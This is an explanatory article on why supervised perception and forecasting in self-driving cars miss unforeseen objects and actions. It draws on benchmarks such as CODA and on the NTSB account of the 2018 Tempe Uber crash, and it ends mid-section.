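# Self-driving cars and unforeseen objects or actions: the limits of supervised perception and the state of unsupervised alternatives

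## What does a self-driving car learn from labelled examples?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. It carries cameras and often radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points). Its computers turn the sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, then use that description to plan a path. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, uses the technology commercially and published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* in 2026.

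Neural networks produce most of a self-driving car's description of its surroundings. They learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as which pixels show a cyclist or which cluster of laser points is a truck. Eventually, though, the car will encounter an object or action that the examples didn't cover. Researchers have proposed several remedies, including networks that learn without labels, but these are hard to judge without a fairly exact understanding of what the labels teach.

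### From one lidar sweep to a path

Engineers usually split driving into modules. Perception describes what is around the car, prediction estimates what other road users will do next, a planner chooses the car's path, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites Stanley, which won a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, as a well-documented early example of this modular design.

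Public research code shows the handovers step by step. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) released the Waymo Open Dataset with a simple reference system. Their cars recorded ten times a second with five cameras and five lidars, and one lidar frame holds about 177,000 points on average. The lidar detector, a network called PointPillars, divides the ground into a grid of 33-centimetre cells and gathers the points above each cell into a column, which gives an image of the scene from above. A second stage uses this image to propose boxes, starting from templates of typical size (4.73 metres long for a vehicle, 0.9 metres for a pedestrian). Each box has a position, length, width, height and heading, and a score for how well its contents fit the category.

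The camera frame goes to a different detector, which draws flat rectangles on the image. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) point out in *nuScenes* that cameras capture the colour and edges that help to tell kinds of object apart, while lidar is far better at locating objects in 3D.

A list of boxes covers a single instant, so a tracker has to link the lists over time. Sun and colleagues' tracker compares each new list with the boxes it already follows and pairs those that overlap enough (the shared volume must be at least half of what the two boxes cover together). It then updates each object's position and velocity, assuming constant speed. Each track has a running score between 0 and 3. A match adds the detector's score and a missed frame subtracts 0.3, so a track at the maximum takes ten missed frames, or one second, to fall to zero. The tracker also ignores any detection that scores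 below 0.2 for its category, so an object that resembles none of the categories never gets a track.

The forecasting module typically works from tracks. For each road user, it extrapolates one path or several plausible ones. *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Najibi, Ji and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of method. The planner then picks a path for the ego vehicle (the self-driving car itself) that stays clear of the forecast paths. In a strict version of this design, the planner cannot respond to anything that perception leaves out.

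On the easier of two difficulty levels, the reference system's tracker missed 40% of the labelled vehicles and 49% of the pedestrians, but swapped identities in under 0.5% of cases. These were all ordinary objects of listed types. However, the system was deliberately simple, and the scoring counts a badly placed box as a miss.

### One network in place of the chain

End-to-end driving treats the whole process from sensor data to driving command as a single learning task, so designers don't have to decide in advance that the scene consists of bounding boxes. The training target is often the path an expert driver took next. This method is usually called behavioural cloning (Stocking, Murez and colleagues, 2023, *Linking vision and motion for self-supervised object-centric perception*). People still supply the answers, but by driving instead of annotating.

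The case for this design is that hand-made interfaces between modules lose information. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle, whom a system with fixed categories may misinterpret. The paper is a position statement without measurements from Wayve, a London company that builds end-to-end systems. It also claims that supervised perception is "largely sufficient given data, time, and resources", and that the real bottleneck is prediction and planning. That would make unforeseen objects less of a worry, but the claim depends on having data, and there are none for an object that nobody thought to collect examples of.

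A drawback of end-to-end design is that its failures are hard to diagnose. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that in a modular system, by contrast, engineers can inspect the intermediate results and usually identify the faulty module.

Companies still disagree about purely end-to-end systems. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, whereas a Waymo executive said that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that verdict, and its own design is a hybrid. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs both objects and "embeddings", lists of numbers with no preset meaning, which can carry information that the object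 outputs leave out. A vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) runs alongside the encoder and draws on Google's Gemini. Virgilio's *Esistono scorciatoie AI per la guida autonoma* reports that a separate layer then checks the proposed paths against physics, traffic rules and collision risk. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two companies' systems differ less than their marketing suggests.

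### Boxes, masks and tracks

A label is the answer a person attaches to a piece of sensor data. It may be a named category and a box drawn around the object, or a pixel mask, which assigns every pixel inside an outline to a category. A track is a series of boxes that share an identity number across frames.

Labelled examples are slow to make. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports that an in-house team outlined everything in 5,000 street images. Each image took more than an hour and a half, including quality control, for a total of at least 7,500 hours. When different annotators outlined the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, so the labels are good but not perfect. For nuScenes, expert annotators boxed objects in two frames per second of recording, and trained labellers at Waymo drew about 12 million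 lidar boxes. Ten years after Cityscapes, *STELLAR* (2026), a study that trained detectors on over 50 million driving examples, still calls collecting and labelling data at massive scale prohibitively expensive.

For all that effort, the lists of categories are short.

| Dataset | Form of label | Categories in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Pixel masks on camera images | 19: bicycle, building, bus, car, fence, motorcycle, person, pole, rider, road, sidewalk, sky, terrain, traffic light, traffic sign, train, truck, vegetation, wall |
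| nuScenes | 3D boxes with tracks | 10: barrier, bicycle, bus, car, construction vehicle, motorcycle, pedestrian, traffic cone, trailer, truck |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 3D boxes in lidar and 2D boxes in images, both with tracks | 4: vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, sign (signs in lidar only) |

Researchers call a fixed list like this a closed set. In Cityscapes, annotators put movable objects without a category, such as luggage, animals and wheeled bins, into a class called "void", and both training and scoring skip those pixels. In nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues labelled 23 kinds of object, then merged similar ones and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations for the detection task. This removed animals, debris, strollers, wheelchairs and ambulances, and combined children, adults, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian". The cutoff was sensible because a handful of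 examples is too few to train or score on, but how common an object is has little to do with how much it matters when it lies in the lane.

Companies keep longer private lists, presumably. A longer list is still a list.

### Training as error reduction

Supervised learning means training a network to reproduce the answers that people supplied. Write $x_i$ for the sensor data of example $i$, $y_i$ for its label, and $f_\theta$ for the network, where $\theta$ stands for its millions of adjustable numbers. Training searches for the $\theta$ that minimises the average error over the $N$ examples:

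$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. For categories, a common choice is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the labelled category. This loss is about 0.1 when $p = 0.9$ and about 2.3 when $p = 0.1$. For boxes, $L$ grows with the gap between the predicted and labelled position, size and heading. The training program calculates whether to raise or lower each number in $\theta$ slightly to reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

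Passengers care about a different quantity, the expected loss on roads the car has yet to drive, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{road}}}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$. The average training loss is a good guide to it only if the examples are roughly a fair sample from $P_{\text{road}}$. All supervised perception therefore relies on the assumption that the road will resemble the training data. A closed set of labels adds a second condition, that the correct label is in the set. A detector that meets an object outside the set can only miss it or mislabel it.

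The first condition fails even in ordinary settings. Sun and colleagues trained one version of their lidar detector only on San Francisco and another only on suburban scenes from Phoenix and Mountain View, then tested both versions in both places. On suburban vehicles, the suburban version scored 44.0 and the San Francisco version 36.7, on a 100-point scale that combines detection with correct heading. In San Francisco, the San Francisco version scored 49.2 on vehicles and 47.6 on pedestrians, while the suburban version scored 42.5 and 29.7. The suburban training data held about a tenth as many pedestrians, which may explain part of the pedestrian gap. But vehicles were plentiful in both training sets, and all the scenes came from American cities in the same dataset, recorded with the same type of sensors.

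Night is a harder case. Caesar and colleagues found that detection performance on the night scenes of nuScenes was lower than on the whole validation set, with a relative drop of 36% for a lidar detector and of 55% and 58% for two camera detectors. The training set also included night scenes, which made up roughly 12% of its frames. They caution that night scenes contain few objects and are harder to label, so some of the drop may come from the measurement itself.

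More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. Sun and colleagues found that increasing the share of training scenes used from 10% to 50% raised the vehicle detection score from 29.7 to 46.3, while adding the remaining half raised it by only 3.5 points.

### Learning without labels

Unsupervised learning is training without human labels. Here the term includes self-supervised learning, in which the data themselves supply the target. For example, a network can predict the next frame of a video from the earlier ones. The loss formula stays the same, with the actual next frame in place of $y_i$. Stocking and colleagues instead train a network to compress a video into a small set of vectors, called slots, and then reconstruct the video from them. Each slot should come to represent one object.

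Najibi and colleagues instead use software that estimates how each lidar point moved between two sweeps, groups points that move together, and draws a box around each group. They then train an ordinary detector on those boxes. Because nobody has to name the objects, the boxes aren't limited to a list of categories. However, an object has to move to get a box.

Learning from unlabelled data still assumes that new scenes will resemble the training data. A network trained on unlabelled video of dry streets has still never had snow in its data. But the sample is easier to widen, because nobody has to spend an hour and a half labelling each image.

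### The ball and the child

Recognising an object and predicting what will happen next are separate problems that are easy to confuse. EuroHPC JU's *Learning Object-Centric Representations for Self-Driving*, the description of a research project that received time on a European supercomputer in 2024 and 2025, gives an example that involves both. When a ball rolls in front of the car, a human driver expects a child to run after it within seconds. The description claims that current driving systems "cannot even recognize the ball", because ordinary driving datasets have too little variety.

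The project makes this claim to motivate its work, and its page cites no test of it. The claim is plausible because none of the public benchmarks in the table has a category for balls. It is probably too strong if applied to every car on the road today. Waymo's vision-language model draws on Gemini's knowledge of the world, which extends far beyond driving data, and a lidar pulse can bounce off a ball even if no network can classify it.

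The ball is an unforeseen object, meaning a thing on or near the road whose kind is absent from the labelled training data. The child is not an unforeseen object, because all three datasets have a category for people on foot, and a detector is likely to box the child once the child is in view. But the data may lack the child's behaviour, a sprint from between two parked cars after a toy. That makes the sprint an unforeseen action, which can come from a familiar kind of road user.

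Solving one problem does not solve the other. Suppose that engineers add "ball" to the list. The tracker now follows the ball, and the forecasting module extrapolates its path to the far kerb. The planner correctly computes that the lane will be clear in two seconds, so it holds the car's speed. The system makes no forecast for the child behind the parked car, because it has no box or track for the child. Suppose instead that a forecasting module has learned from thousands of recordings that children chase balls. If its only input is a list of tracked objects, and the detector gave the ball no box, the module cannot apply what it has learned.

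## Why does a trained detector miss objects it has never seen?

When a detector fails to draw a box around a ball, the cause is usually how it was trained. The formula that turns its scores into probabilities doesn't allow the answer "none of these". Training also usually treats unlabelled parts of an image as background, which teaches the network to ignore objects that nobody outlined.

### Probabilities that must sum to one

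A typical classifier produces one raw score per category and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For $K$ categories with scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of category $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Dividing each exponential by the total of all the exponentials makes the probabilities sum to one for any input. Suppose a classifier has only the categories car, pedestrian and cyclist, and a picture of a mattress produces the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, so the probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the classifier labels the mattress a car. Subtracting ten from all three scores would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The output therefore can't show that all three categories fit badly.

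The probabilities also depend on the size of the scores. Multiplying the scores by three, to 6.0, 3.0 and 0.3, raises the first probability to about 0.95, even though the ranking is the same and there is no new evidence about the mattress.

This kind of inflation can happen without anyone multiplying the scores by hand. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, multiplying an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$ eventually moves it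 into a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax pushes the top probability towards 1. The proof covers almost every starting point $x$, provided no two categories have identical rows in $V$.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly apply to camera images, as Hein and colleagues point out. Their image experiments gave a milder version of the same result. A network trained on small photographs in ten categories had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs from those categories. Its confidence was 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on random noise, although none of the ten answers was right for either. A network that spread its probability evenly across the categories would have a confidence of 0.10. Additional training on noise images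 reduced the confidence on house numbers to 0.26, but it stayed at 0.76 on a second collection of everyday photographs from other categories. Unforeseen objects on a road probably resemble that second collection more than they resemble noise.

Newer work finds the same fault in detectors and lidar networks. *OOVDet* (2026) shows pictures in which a baseline detector confidently puts unknown objects into known categories, but these are selected examples and don't show how often this happens. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded real obstacles on or beside roads, such as ladders, shopping carts and fallen signs, then tested lidar networks trained on 19 ordinary categories. Ideally, a network would assign lower confidence to a laser point on an unknown object than to one on a known object. One network did so in only 26% of such pairs, compared with the 50% expected by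 chance. Four others did so in 70% to 79% of pairs, so the fault is not universal.

### Unlabelled regions count as background

A detector has to decide where objects are as well as what they are. Many designs first propose a large number of candidate boxes, then score each one for the known categories and for an extra category, "background". Training counts anything the annotators left out as background, including real objects, so a high background score doesn't distinguish an object that fits "none of these" categories from empty space.

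*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) explains how training makes a detector miss unlabelled objects. During training, a candidate box that overlaps a labelled box by at least half counts as an object. Every other candidate counts as background, and the loss pushes its object score down. If a picture contains a pram that nobody has boxed, the network learns to suppress it. The unlisted strollers, animals and debris in nuScenes become background examples in this way, whereas Cityscapes avoids some of this by leaving its "void" pixels out of training. Some detectors, including RetinaNet, give each category a separate yes-or-no score, so the scores need not sum to one as they do with softmax, but these detectors are also trained to treat unlabelled regions as background.

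The same paper measured this effect by training a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, on everyday photographs with labels for 20 categories and testing how many objects from 60 other categories it could find. Its average recall was 10.9%. Average recall is the share of objects for which the detector drew a good enough box, averaged over looser and stricter standards of overlap. In a second run, the background examples came mostly from inside labelled boxes, where an unlabelled object is unlikely, and recall rose to 18.0%. The paper's full method cuts out the labelled objects and pastes them onto a background made by enlarging a small patch of the same photograph, which rarely contains any other object. It also trains on the original photographs, but only to outline objects within their boxes. This raised recall to 30.8%. All three runs used the same labels, so the differences come from how training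 treated everything that wasn't labelled.

A detector seems more likely to find an unfamiliar object if it resembles a labelled category. Mask R-CNN, trained on 20 categories that included dogs, cows and horses, found 79% of the bears but 0.4% of the carrots. A self-driving car may therefore be more likely to detect an unforeseen animal than unforeseen debris. These numbers come from everyday photographs, although the paper also reports an improvement on street scenes.

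*Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that trains on the suppressed objects. It searches the training images for likely objects without a label and uses them to train an additional "unknown" category.

### The CODA test

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested standard detectors on real road scenes. Its 1,500 camera images, selected from recordings made in Germany, Singapore and China, contain 5,937 objects of 34 kinds. Each object blocks a possible path of the car or is about to. More than 90% of the objects fall outside a list of six common kinds of road user. Traffic cones and barriers make up a majority, and the rest include dogs and strollers.

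Li and colleagues trained each of six detector designs on three driving datasets, then ran them on the CODA images without further training. The main score ignored category names, so a box around a dog counted as a success even if the detector labeled it "pedestrian". The table gives average recall for RetinaNet, the design with the best result.

| Training data | Recall on its own test images | Recall on CODA | Recall on CODA at 50% overlap | Recall on CODA's common categories |
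|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA10M | 50.7% | 11.9% | 25.2% | 28.7% |
| BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 27.5% |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 47.7% | 8.4% | 15.6% | 24.5% |

No detector exceeded 12.8% on average. Even at the looser standard of 50% overlap, the best one missed about three quarters of the objects. Mislabeling an object did not count against a detector, so the errors were mainly missing or badly placed boxes, which fits background suppression better than softmax overconfidence.

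The scoring was also lenient in counting uncertain boxes. The SODA10M version of RetinaNet drew an average of 86 boxes per image, many of them presumably doubtful. When Li and colleagues counted only the ten highest-scoring boxes per image, recall for the BDD100K version fell from 12.8% to 4.8%, though ordinary cars may take up most of those ten boxes on a busy street.

The low score partly reflects how the test was built. For 1,057 of the 1,500 scenes, Li and colleagues' software discarded any object that an existing detector had already found, leaving only objects that one good detector had missed. The other scenes were not filtered this way, and the best detector's score on the filtered scenes (10.2%) was not far below its overall score, so the filter explains only some of the failure. New cities and unfamiliar cameras probably explain some more.

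These detectors are now several years old. On a benchmark of everyday photographs, *CODE* (2026) reports finding 86.0% of the unknown objects, compared with 24.6% for an earlier method. Methods like this build on models pretrained on vast collections of images, and *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* (2023) cautions that the pretraining data will inevitably have included the "unknown" objects. *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) gives recent results on the CODA images, but it tests models that answer in words, so its score of 5.18 for general perception can't be compared with recall.

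The newest road figures, from Yan and colleagues, are also poor, but mostly because of false alarms. The researchers set each system's alarm threshold to catch 95% of the unknown laser points in a separate group of scenes, then applied it to the test scenes. The points the best system marked as unknown and the points that really were unknown overlapped by only 1.07%. Unknown objects account for about 300 points per frame on average, so even a modest rate of false alarms among all the other points produces far more false detections than real ones. A detector that raises alarms over ordinary road is hard to drive with, as is one that misses three quarters of the obstacles.

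### Familiar objects in unfamiliar form

The last column of the CODA table covers pedestrians, cyclists, cars and other kinds of objects that the detectors had been trained to detect. RetinaNet still found less than 30% of them, because CODA includes such objects only when they look unusual. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects similar cases for a larger benchmark, including bicycles hanging from the back of a car, cars with open doors and motorcycles under rain covers.

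A supervised network learns any feature that lowers its training loss. In ordinary recordings, trucks stand on their wheels and show their rear doors to the traffic behind, so these features help the network identify them. The label "truck" does not distinguish the features that define a truck from those that usually accompany one. An overturned truck may show only its roof or underside, and a person in an inflatable costume may lack the outline, clothing texture and gait shared by pedestrians in the training set. Li and colleagues give an overturned truck as an example of an object that a detector may miss, but they did not test that case.

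There is indirect evidence that networks rely on the appearance and setting of their training scenes. Xia and colleagues tested detectors trained on nuScenes on scenes from that dataset and four others. For familiar categories, the camera-based detector SparseBEV had a recall of 61% on nuScenes and 7% on the other datasets. Giving another detector, BEVStereo, a larger image network raised its recall on nuScenes from 37% to 52% but lowered it on the other datasets from 16% to 13%. Part of the loss probably comes from geometry, since each dataset uses different cameras in different positions.

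Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added camera input to a lidar network. The network's score on known categories rose by 13.5 points in familiar types of scenes but fell by 2.7 points on routes with unknown obstacles and different surroundings. A second network did slightly better with cameras in both settings. None of these experiments separates the effect of texture from that of context, so it remains unclear how much each contributes on the road.

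### What lidar recovers after a miss

In a strictly modular system, an object without a bounding box never reaches the planner, and an occasional detection may not help much. If the detector scores a mattress at 0.3 in one frame and misses it in the next, the track's score in the Waymo Open Dataset's reference tracker falls back to zero.

Engineers can add a safeguard that does not depend on object categories. Software removes the laser points from the ground, groups the remaining points that lie close together, and reports any group in the car's path as an unknown obstacle.

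Li and colleagues used a search of this kind to find candidates for CODA, and they also tested it as a detector on 399 unusual objects that they had picked by hand from the German recordings. The lidar search needed no labels for these objects. At 50% overlap, it found 44.9% of the large objects and 23.8% of the medium-sized ones, while Faster R-CNN, a standard camera detector, found 8.3% and 6.7%. At a looser 30% overlap, it found 63.9% of the large objects, and Faster R-CNN found 28.8%.

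The search was meant to guard against closed-set errors, but it still relied on supervised networks to discard trees, buildings and ordinary traffic. One of these networks sorts each pixel into the Cityscapes categories. If it made a closed-set error and labelled a grey mattress "road" or "wall", the search would discard the lidar group that had correctly marked the mattress.

Flat objects are a problem even without such a filter, because software tends to remove them along with the ground. Najibi and colleagues, for example, fit a nearly horizontal plane to the laser points and set aside everything close to it. Their system also removes points that appear to move slower than 20 centimetres per second, because it is looking for moving road users. That step would remove a mattress lying still in the lane. Xia and colleagues note that lidar alone cannot detect cables or nails close to the road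 surface. They also list open manholes among their unusual objects, and a hole produces no raised group of points for the software to report.

Thin, distant objects can fall between a lidar's beams. If the beams are a third of a degree apart vertically, the gap between them at 50 metres is about 29 centimetres, so a plank ten centimetres high may return no points. It will return points as the car gets closer, but the car will then have less time to brake.

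Soft, harmless objects cause the opposite error. A group of points gives a position and a rough shape, and a drifting plastic bag can be shaped much like a lump of concrete. A car that brakes hard for every group will sometimes stop for a bag in fast traffic and risk being hit from behind. If engineers make the safeguard ignore small groups, it will also ignore some bricks. Xia and colleagues argue that the planner needs a description of the object to determine whether a collision would matter and whether the object might suddenly move. An "unknown obstacle" box around a dog is much better than no box, but it doesn't indicate that the dog might run.

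### Would more labels solve the problem?

Companies could label more kinds of objects, and the CODA results give some support for doing so. Detectors trained on BDD100K did best on objects outside the common categories, which Li and colleagues attribute to BDD100K's longer list of categories. Cones and barriers make up most of CODA's objects, and nuScenes already has categories for both, so labels for those two kinds alone would probably raise the scores substantially.

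Software can also reduce the work of labelling. When Li and colleagues searched ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes, their software ruled out nearly 90% of them. People then examined the remaining scenes, roughly 100,000, and found a suitable object in 1,057. The automatic search had raised the share of suitable scenes from about one in a thousand to about one in a hundred.

Most kinds of object are much rarer than that. Collecting 10,000 annotations, the nuScenes cutoff, for an object that appears once in every 100,000 scenes would take a billion scenes, a thousand times as many as ONCE contains. A few examples are not enough, at least with the methods available in 2022. Li and colleagues gave two techniques for scarce data one labelled example of each of the 34 kinds, and the better technique reached an average recall of 6.7%.

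Adding a category also leaves the training rule unchanged. The detector learns to find prams, for example, but it still learns to treat every unlabelled object as background. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* presents a method that changes this rule without requiring extra annotation. When trained on 20 labelled categories, the method found more objects in a set of YouTube videos than standard training did with 80.

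Adding new categories also doesn't help a detector recognise an overturned lorry, because "lorry" is already a category. The training set lacks pictures of overturned lorries and of other familiar objects in unusual positions. Nobody can list all these cases in advance, though statistical methods can estimate how many kinds remain unseen.

Labelling more examples is worth the money for objects that are common enough to collect, such as cones, prams and wheelchairs. For an object that a fleet encounters once in several years, the car needs a way to detect it without assigning it to a category and then assess whether it is dangerous.

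## Why are unfamiliar actions hard even when every object is recognised?

A self-driving car can mispredict what happens next even when it has correctly located and identified every object. Its forecasting module learns from recordings of how people usually drive, cycle and walk, so its predictions can be wrong when someone does something that isn't in those recordings.

### Past tracks in, weighted paths out

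Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, define the task formally. A scene consists of the tracks of all road users, a map of the lanes and how they connect, and a note of which road users need a forecast. The track of road user $i$ splits at the present moment, $T_{\text{obs}}$, into a known past and an unknown future:

$$x^{(i)}_{\text{hist}} = \big(x^{(i)}_1, \dots, x^{(i)}_{T_{\text{obs}}}\big), \qquad x^{(i)}_{\text{fut}} = \big(x^{(i)}_{T_{\text{obs}}+1}, \dots, x^{(i)}_{T_{\text{tot}}}\big)$$

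The forecaster has to estimate the second part from everyone's past and the map.

The forecasting model usually converts each track and each stretch of lane into a list of numbers. A transformer, a type of network that learns which items in a set affect which others, then combines the lists, so the forecast for a turning car can reflect the cyclist beside it. The model outputs a handful of possible paths, each with a weight. A car nearing a junction might get 0.6 for going straight on and 0.3 for turning right, with the remaining 0.1 spread over several less likely paths.

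The model is trained to match the recorded future. A common training rule takes the predicted path closest to the recorded one, moves it closer and raises its probability. Over many scenes, the probabilities come to reflect how often people took each kind of path. Softmax makes the probabilities of the predicted paths sum to one, so none is left for any other path.

The usual scores do little to discourage this. One common score is the distance between the recorded end point and the nearest of six predicted end points, so a forecaster does well if any of its six paths was right, however little weight it had. A stricter score adds $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the weight of that nearest path. Raising this weight from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers the penalty from 0.98 to 0.25, which improves the score as much as reducing the position error by 73 centimetres. But a planner's decision to brake depends on whether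 the chance that a child will run into the road is 1% or 50%.

### What the inputs take for granted

Every input to a forecaster helps because people are mostly predictable. A past track is useful if people tend to keep moving as they were, but it must be unbroken, since a single position gives no speed or direction. The category narrows down speed and likely goals. For example, a cyclist in a lane will probably continue along it. The map helps because drivers follow lanes and pedestrians tend to cross at crossings, and the tracks of other road users help because people give way and keep their distance in familiar ways. Object-centred dynamics models, which work from slots instead of labelled tracks, also learn regularities from recorded behaviour.

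Engineers have good reason to accept these assumptions. Navarro and colleagues trained a small forecaster that received only the target's past track. On ordinary test scenes, its best path ended an average of 10.7 metres from the true end point. Wayformer, which also receives data on the map and other road users, was off by 2.3 metres. Wayformer is about 24 times as large, so the extra inputs may not account for the whole gap.

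The same inputs can lead to wrong predictions when someone ignores the lane or crosses halfway between two junctions. A network trained on recordings will give such a path a low weight if similar paths were rare in them. Engineers can also hand-code the assumption that people won't take such paths, as they did in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, at a point with no pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the recorded data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software computed.

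| Seconds before impact | Category assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
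| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its category. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of travelling along that lane. An object in the category "other" was given no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. The woman's category changed repeatedly, so the software kept having to predict her path without them. Whenever one category lasted long enough to produce a moving forecast, the software predicted that she would ride or drive along the next lane.

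The software was also not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. This gap might not have mattered by itself, because the software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement. But to do so it had to keep detecting the person and classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

The Tempe crash is a mixed case, because the classifier failed as well as the forecaster. But the sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. If the system had kept her successive positions together, they would have shown an object moving steadily across the road, however it was classified. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just early enough. The recorded speeds put the car about 48 metres from the point of impact at that time, and it needed about 42 metres to stop, even within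 Uber's limits on automatic braking (7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³).

Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained the drivers to watch for them. However, its software did not account for this behaviour.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed and to consider that a pedestrian might be trying to cross mid-road. In Uber's simulation, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This was a weak test because Uber already knew which crash the new version had to prevent. The repair also resembles adding "ball" to a list of labels, because it covers an action only after someone has thought of it.

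The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not any of these software faults. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture. The company had cut the crew from two people to one, seldom checked the videos of its drivers, and switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was in control. Uber's system also delayed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because the company feared false alarms. The NTSB also listed the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. These failures explain why no person or backup system caught the forecasting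 error in time, but a better safety driver would not have made the forecast more accurate.

### Tests on risky and altered scenes

Most forecasters now learn from data what Uber's engineers had partly written as rules in their 2018 system. Navarro and colleagues tested five forecasters using about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset. They gave each scene a safety score, which is high when, for example, several road users' manoeuvres cut across one vehicle's intended path. They then trained the forecasters on lower-scoring scenes and tested them on the top 15%.

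The table compares ordinary scenes, similar to those used in training, with the held-out risky ones. Final error is the distance for the best of six predicted paths. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of the path another road user actually took.

| Forecaster | Final error, ordinary scenes | Final error, risky scenes | Collision rate, ordinary scenes | Collision rate, risky scenes |
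|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own track only | 10.96 m | 11.29 m | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.76 m | 3.35 m | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| SceneTransformer | 3.83 m | 4.14 m | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Wayformer | 2.11 m | 2.36 m | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| MTR | 3.19 m | 3.52 m | 5.5% | 7.0% |

On average, the final error rose by about 11% and the collision rate by about 26%. With a random split of the scenes instead, both figures changed by less than 1%. Wayformer's final error was about a fifth of that of the forecaster without a map, but more of its predicted paths resulted in a collision.

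These drops are moderate, and they probably underestimate the drop for unforeseen actions. A scene in the top 15% isn't rare, and it need not contain any action absent from the training set. The results are also limited because each model was trained only once per split, and MTR was cut to less than half its normal size to save computing power.

In a second experiment, Navarro and colleagues removed bystanders, the road users that human annotators had earlier marked as not affecting a vehicle's behaviour. Removing them should leave a sensible forecast unchanged. The researchers held out the 15% of scenes with the most bystanders and deleted those bystanders before testing. The final error rose by 21% to 27% for the four larger forecasters. It also rose by 12% for the small forecaster, which the deletions could not affect because it had no access to other road users. Roughly half of the increase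 may therefore come from the scenes being harder. The rest suggests that forecasters rely on surroundings that have little to do with what the vehicle will do.

A wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a wrong manoeuvre, because a planner can update its path many times before a conflict. Testing this requires a simulation in which the planner's choices affect what happens next. Simulated pedestrians often behave too regularly to challenge a planner, so *HABIT* (2025) transfers human movements from video and motion capture into the driving simulator CARLA. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds rare but recoverable situations to an existing planner test. These include jaywalkers who appear at close range, turns through dense traffic and two pedestrians who cross one after the other.

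### When the action is a message

A police officer stands in the middle of a junction and raises one palm towards a car. The car's detector correctly labels her "pedestrian", and its forecaster correctly predicts that she will stay where she is, but neither output includes her instruction to stop.

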